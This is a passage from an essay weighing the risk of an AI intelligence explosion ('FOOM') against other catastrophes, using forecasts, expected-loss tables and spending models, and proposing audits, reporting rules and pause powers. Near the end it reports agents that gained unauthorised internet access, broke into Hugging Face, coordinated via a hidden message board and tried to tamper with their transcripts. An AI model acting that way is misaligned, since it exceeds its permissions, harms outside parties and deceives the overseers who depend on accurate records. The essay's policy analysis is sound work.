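This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about bias or misinformation. But the experiments don't test the critics' claim about laws, money and researchers' time, because those are limited and people filling in a questionnaire can rate every risk highly without choosing between them.

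The evidence on governments is less systematic. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations working on it, did not fall as concern about extinction grew. These examples make a large distraction effect unlikely, though nobody knows what governments would have done if they had never heard of existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs.

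Talking about extinction may also be a poor way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about it have not led to sustained public action. They think concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as effects on jobs, relationships and mental health, and they checked this by testing messages on 1,063 people.

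### AI and the other hazards side by side

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known list of risks that includes both AI and physical hazards. The table compares some of his estimates with the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 |
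|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards other than disease | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pandemics | about 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |

Ord's column covers the permanent collapse of civilisation and inescapable dystopia as well as extinction, because he counts all three as existential catastrophes. His figures for natural hazards start from the kind of records geologists and astronomers keep, but his 10% for AI is a judgement. He has explained it as roughly a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity doesn't survive the transition. He warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

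The tournament's participants exchanged arguments for months and could win money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons about AI were mostly informal speculation, without quantitative models. The two groups gave the same median estimate for natural hazards, for which there are records. Their medians differed about eightfold on AI and a hundredfold on engineered pandemics.

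If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more than the experts, because people with general training in forecasting have outperformed specialists in other fields. In this tournament, the superforecasters predicted short-term AI progress less accurately than the experts did, but short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to views about long-term risk.

AI comes first in all three columns, but the ranking depends on how severe the disaster is. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the median superforecaster gave nuclear war a 4% chance by 2100 and AI about 2%. Someone who cares mostly about preventing hundreds of millions of deaths could therefore accept these forecasts and still put nuclear war first.

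RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) compares six risks: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The US Congress asked for the comparison, according to AEI, another Washington think tank. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, estimated likelihoods only "where feasible" and concentrated instead on what causes each risk, how uncertain it is and whether it will change over the next decade. It found that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising and would probably continue to rise, but it did not expect asteroids or supervolcanoes to add to the increase.

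Researchers have also ranked AI against other hazards without agreed probabilities. In PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, they judged AI to be probably a greater danger than solar flares, pandemics or super-eruptions, and the hardest of the four to predict. That difficulty makes the ranking less secure. They added that AI might reduce some of the other risks, and Ng gives the example of a faster response to pandemics.

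The hazards also overlap. If someone uses AI to design a pathogen, the resulting pandemic could go in either of two rows of the table. Swoboda and colleagues treat this kind of misuse as one of the two main ways AI might cause extinction, and it doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The other is that AI escapes human control and pursues its own goals, and the argument for this usually includes an intelligence explosion. An accident with an AI that controls nuclear weapons wouldn't require one, and Richards and colleagues think such an accident is more likely with a flawed system than with a superintelligent one.

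None of these assessments gives a probability for FOOM, and nobody can work one out from the figures for AI. The total risk from AI has two parts:

risk from AI = (chance of a FOOM × chance that it ends in catastrophe) + (chance of no FOOM × chance of an AI catastrophe anyway)

Suppose a FOOM would end in catastrophe half the time. Ord's 10% would then fit either a 15% chance of a FOOM and a 3% chance of catastrophe if there isn't one, or a 1% chance of a FOOM and a 9.6% chance of catastrophe if there isn't one. People who quote the 10% as evidence that a FOOM is likely are therefore mistaken, and so are critics who think an argument against FOOM is enough to refute Ord's estimate.

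## Deciding what to do when the evidence differs in kind

Governments and funders have to decide whether to spend anything on preventing a FOOM, and when, without an agreed probability. In 2017 Robin Hanson called FOOM "still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk now". He argued that if AI improves gradually across many companies, people will see problems in real systems and can tackle them with more knowledge and money than they have today. A FOOM, in his view, would leave no time to learn, so any useful work has to come before it.

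In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, Hanson compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He accepted that the case for waiting fails if AI might arrive all at once. If AI could come in any year and the average wait is two centuries, the chance is half a percent each year, which he thought high enough to justify starting immediately. But he expected much smoother progress, with human-level AI at least a century away.

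### Urgency without a FOOM

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, answered Hanson's 2017 claim in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. He gave four reasons to hurry that don't require one project to pull ahead:

- Human property rights probably won't hold up once AIs are far more capable than people, even if many AIs share the gains.
- Giving an AI human values makes it more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level AIs lack those values, safer ones may never become competitive.
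- AIs' control of the economy may grow slowly by their standards but quickly by ours.
- Superintelligent AI may arrive soon after human-level AI and could manipulate what people believe and want.

These reasons are as speculative as FOOM, but they widen the range of futures in which early work would help. Hanson replied that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, so it makes sense to save them until the signs are clear, while a few people keep watch to warn everyone else. Another reader objected that fifty Einsteins wouldn't have discovered general relativity fifty times as fast. Dai added that money saved today may be of little use later, because the shortage will be of qualified researchers.

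One commenter used Hanson's reasoning to argue for working on FOOM first. Suppose FOOM and gradual progress are equally likely, and gradual progress would produce enough evidence to attract ten times the funding. Today's money should then go to the FOOM scenario, because later funders can deal with the gradual one.

Hanson's argument for waiting is much weaker now than in 2019, by his own standard. He wanted people to study concrete systems, and AI now does part of the research at AI companies. People still disagree about how much to spend and on what.

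### Comparing a measured risk with a disputed one

A standard way to compare risks is by expected loss, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give figures for pandemics, a fairly well-measured hazard. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, which suggests a 1% chance each year. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so the expected loss is $160 billion a year.

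The harm from a FOOM that kills everyone is easier to estimate than the probability of one. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, which comes to $3,300 trillion for 330 million people. The table shows how the comparison depends on the probability that a FOOM both happens and kills everyone.

| Chance per year | Expected US loss per year | Compared with the pandemic |
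|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.3 trillion | 21 times as large |
| 1 in 10,000 | $330 billion | twice as large |
| 1 in 100,000 | $33 billion | a fifth as large |
| 1 in 1 million | $3.3 billion | a fiftieth as large |

The ranking reverses at about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 0.5% a century. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which by coincidence is almost exactly this rate when spread evenly over the years. The median expert gave 3%, about eight times as high. Both estimates cover extinction from AI by any route, not just through a FOOM.

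Better data on pandemics would hardly help settle the ranking. The $16 trillion estimate was based on an assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total is now over 1.2 million. Doubling the estimated cost would move the point at which the ranking reverses to about 1 in 10,000 a year, a small change compared with the range of opinion about FOOM.

### What the next dollar buys

The larger risk isn't always the better one to spend money on. Shulman and Thornley think that $32 billion a year could easily cut the annual chance of a COVID-like pandemic from 1% to 0.8%, which would save $32 billion a year in expected losses. Suppose the risk from FOOM is 1 in 1,000 a year, but nobody knows how to prevent one, so the same $32 billion removes only 0.5% of that risk. That would save about $16 billion a year. Pandemic prevention would then be the better use of the money, even though the expected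 loss from FOOM is 21 times as large.

Conversely, if the risk from FOOM is only 1 in 100,000 a year, a $100 million reporting system that cuts it by 2% saves $660 million, more than six times its cost. Whether to spend more depends on how much risk the next dollar removes, which for FOOM is even harder to estimate than the risk itself.

Shulman and Thornley apply this test to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With a low value for each life and a steep discount for future benefits, that reduction is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the package passes. The 0.1 figure is their own judgement, and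 the package would fail if the reduction were less than about 0.06 points. The case for the pandemic measures depends less on that judgement, because preventing another COVID-19 would be enough to justify their cost.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

A probability from an argument is only as good as the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula:

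P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose a safety report gives a risk of one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

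Such mistakes happen even in physics. A safety analysis for a particle collider in New York put the risk of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. Two researchers noticed that the argument ignored survivorship bias only after the collider had been running for five years, though their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

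The formula is a reason to doubt very low estimates of the chance of a FOOM. Suppose someone argues from diminishing returns and limited compute that the chance of a FOOM this century is one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that this argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of a FOOM if it is, the overall probability is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the original estimate. A 10% chance of a flaw is not excessive, given Whitfill and Wu's contradictory results on compute.

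It also counts against people who are confident that a FOOM will happen. Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance of a FOOM, provided that AI takes over the research, returns to research stay high, compute doesn't run short and rivals can't keep up. If there is a 20% chance that the whole argument holds, and a 1% chance of a FOOM otherwise, the overall probability is about 19%. If there is only a 2% chance that the argument holds, the overall probability is less than 3%.

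*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so anyone who follows this approach ends up with a guess. The formula can still show how much confidence a conclusion requires. If a FOOM has a 5% chance when the sceptic's argument is flawed, the sceptic can put the overall probability below 1 in 10,000 only if the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 500. Price adds that the engineers who warned about the Challenger launch had no large statistical trials either, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

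A conclusion is safer when the arguments for it are independent. Three arguments that each have a 20% chance of failing would all fail only 0.8% of the time if their failures were unrelated. The sceptics' arguments about diminishing returns and compute are related, because both extrapolate from research done mostly by humans. AI systems that were much better than human researchers at learning from small experiments might undermine both. Hanson's argument that rivals copy one another is more independent, though it doesn't rule out an industry-wide explosion.

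### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If a large enough loss can outweigh any small probability, people could use expected loss to justify almost anything. Yudkowsky gave this problem its usual name in *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile.

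Any way of ruling this out has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may recommend giving up a guaranteed benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of a far greater one. It may allow people to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

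Some answers avoid the mugging without ignoring all small probabilities. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that people can discount a tiny chance of a huge reward if there are many similar chances on the other side. Ord and colleagues make a similar argument about the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Because there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

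FOOM differs from the pencil example because it has a proposed mechanism, parts of which researchers can measure. The cancelling argument works better against particular policies. A pause in one country might reduce the risk by giving safety researchers more time, or increase it by handing the lead to a less careful developer. Without evidence about which effect is larger, the size of the possible disaster is not a reason to choose the pause.

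Another answer is to count only people alive today, which makes the loss finite. Some advocates also count all the people who might ever live, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this would make preventing extinction everyone's top priority at all times. Given the finite loss in the table, very small probabilities justify only modest spending. If the risk were Ng's 1 in 10 million per century, eliminating it would be worth about $3.3 million a year to the United States.

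### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, used the same kind of finite loss to calculate how much the United States should spend. Jones is the economist whose growth model underlies most models of the AI feedback loop. His starting point is that someone whose life is worth $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than the country's annual output per person. His baseline makes these assumptions:

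- Without any spending on prevention, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period.
- No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the part that is removable.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best policy in this model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

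The result depends heavily on the probability that people disagree about. With Jones's other baseline values, his equation puts the best level of spending at zero when the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly, is only about 0.05% per decade, which justifies no spending. The experts' 3% is about eight times higher, at nearly 0.4% per decade, and justifies spending about 5% of GDP, or well over a trillion dollars a year.

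Jones also assumes how effective the spending would be. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact figure but that it was far above current spending. Even 1% of GDP would be more than $310 billion a year, and it is doubtful that there are enough qualified researchers to spend it well. The calculation covers misuse by people as well as loss of control, so it isn't an estimate for FOOM. Jones also takes the development of AI as given and doesn't consider whether to slow it. *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 explanation of the framework by a fellow economist, discloses that Jones is now on leave at Anthropic, though he wrote the paper before that.

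I would take Jones's result as a good reason to spend more than almost nothing, and a poor guide to the amount.

### Policies for people who disagree about the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development. One of their readers asked whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high. This is a fair addition because a policy that has few downsides but works only against small risks would pass their test.

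Chan and colleagues propose measures of both kinds. They want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide their research spending. Independent evaluators might test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use only internally or don't specify what to measure.

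They also ask governments to consider ways to limit a scale-up of automated research. A government could allow further development only if monitoring is adequate, or cap how far capabilities may rise in a given period. Data centres could prepare to pause particular research workloads, and companies could run some tests on networks cut off from the internet. Governments would also write emergency plans for a loss of control, mass unemployment or an international crisis, and rehearse them in war games.

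Support for reporting extends well beyond people who expect an explosion. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario in calling for transparency, independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should look out for one. These measures are useful even if progress is ordinary, because they also help expose security failures and exaggerated claims.

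Limits on development are harder to justify if the estimated risk is low. They could delay medical advances, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse them, for example by slowing every company except one it favours. Rivalry between countries is another obstacle. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators and slower development in both the United States and China. According to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI quickly supported him, but President Trump rejected the idea because America might lose its lead.

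Governments can prepare limits now without imposing them. Drafting the legal powers, building a way to pause workloads and working out how to verify an agreement with China would cost far less than a pause, and a government that began only after an explosion had started would probably be too late. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues on similar grounds against putting off preparation for risks that aren't yet immediate. These powers could still be abused, so the law should state what evidence would activate the limits and when they would expire.

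### Observations that should trigger stronger action

The most useful warning signs are those on which believers and sceptics make different predictions. The table lists five, with the people best placed to notice each one. The 15% in the first row is the rough threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for a self-sustaining loop.

| Observation | Why it would matter | Who could make it |
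|---|---|---|
| In a randomised trial, a better model raises research effort by 15% or more per ECI point | The feedback loop may be strong enough to sustain itself | AI companies, with auditors checking the results |
| Efficiency doubles faster each time, although staff and compute grow no faster than before | Progress is feeding on itself | AI companies, and auditors who can see internal data |
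| AI completes month-long research projects without people steering it | Human labour is no longer the main bottleneck | Independent evaluators such as METR |
| One company's lead over its rivals keeps growing | The gains are staying in one place, as in a FOOM | Governments with access to several companies' unreleased models |
| AI agents evade monitoring or break out of test environments | Fast progress would be harder to control | AI companies, evaluators and the firms that the agents attack |

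The last of these has already happened. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working on security tests in isolation communicated through a makeshift message board. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident makes it more likely that an explosion in AI progress would end badly, though it is no evidence that one will happen. It justifies stricter containment regardless of how likely a FOOM is.

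No single sign of acceleration justifies drastic action, because a temporary growth spurt could produce either of the first two. Either should prompt an outside audit. If both appeared together and AI was also completing long projects alone, it would be reasonable to limit the scaling up of automated research while auditors checked the data. Narayanan and Kapoor have some reason to accept such a trigger. A footnote in the Asterisk statement quotes them as saying that their view of AI as a normal technology is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. By the same logic, governments should relax the limits if AI takes over most of the research and progress doesn't speed up.

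The signs are useful only if the data arrive in time. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. A company that reported once a year might file only one report in that period, so it would have to report at least quarterly, and more often as automation increased. If a FOOM began at a sharp threshold, even monthly reports might show nothing unusual beforehand, and people would have to rely on the monitoring, containment and emergency powers already in place.
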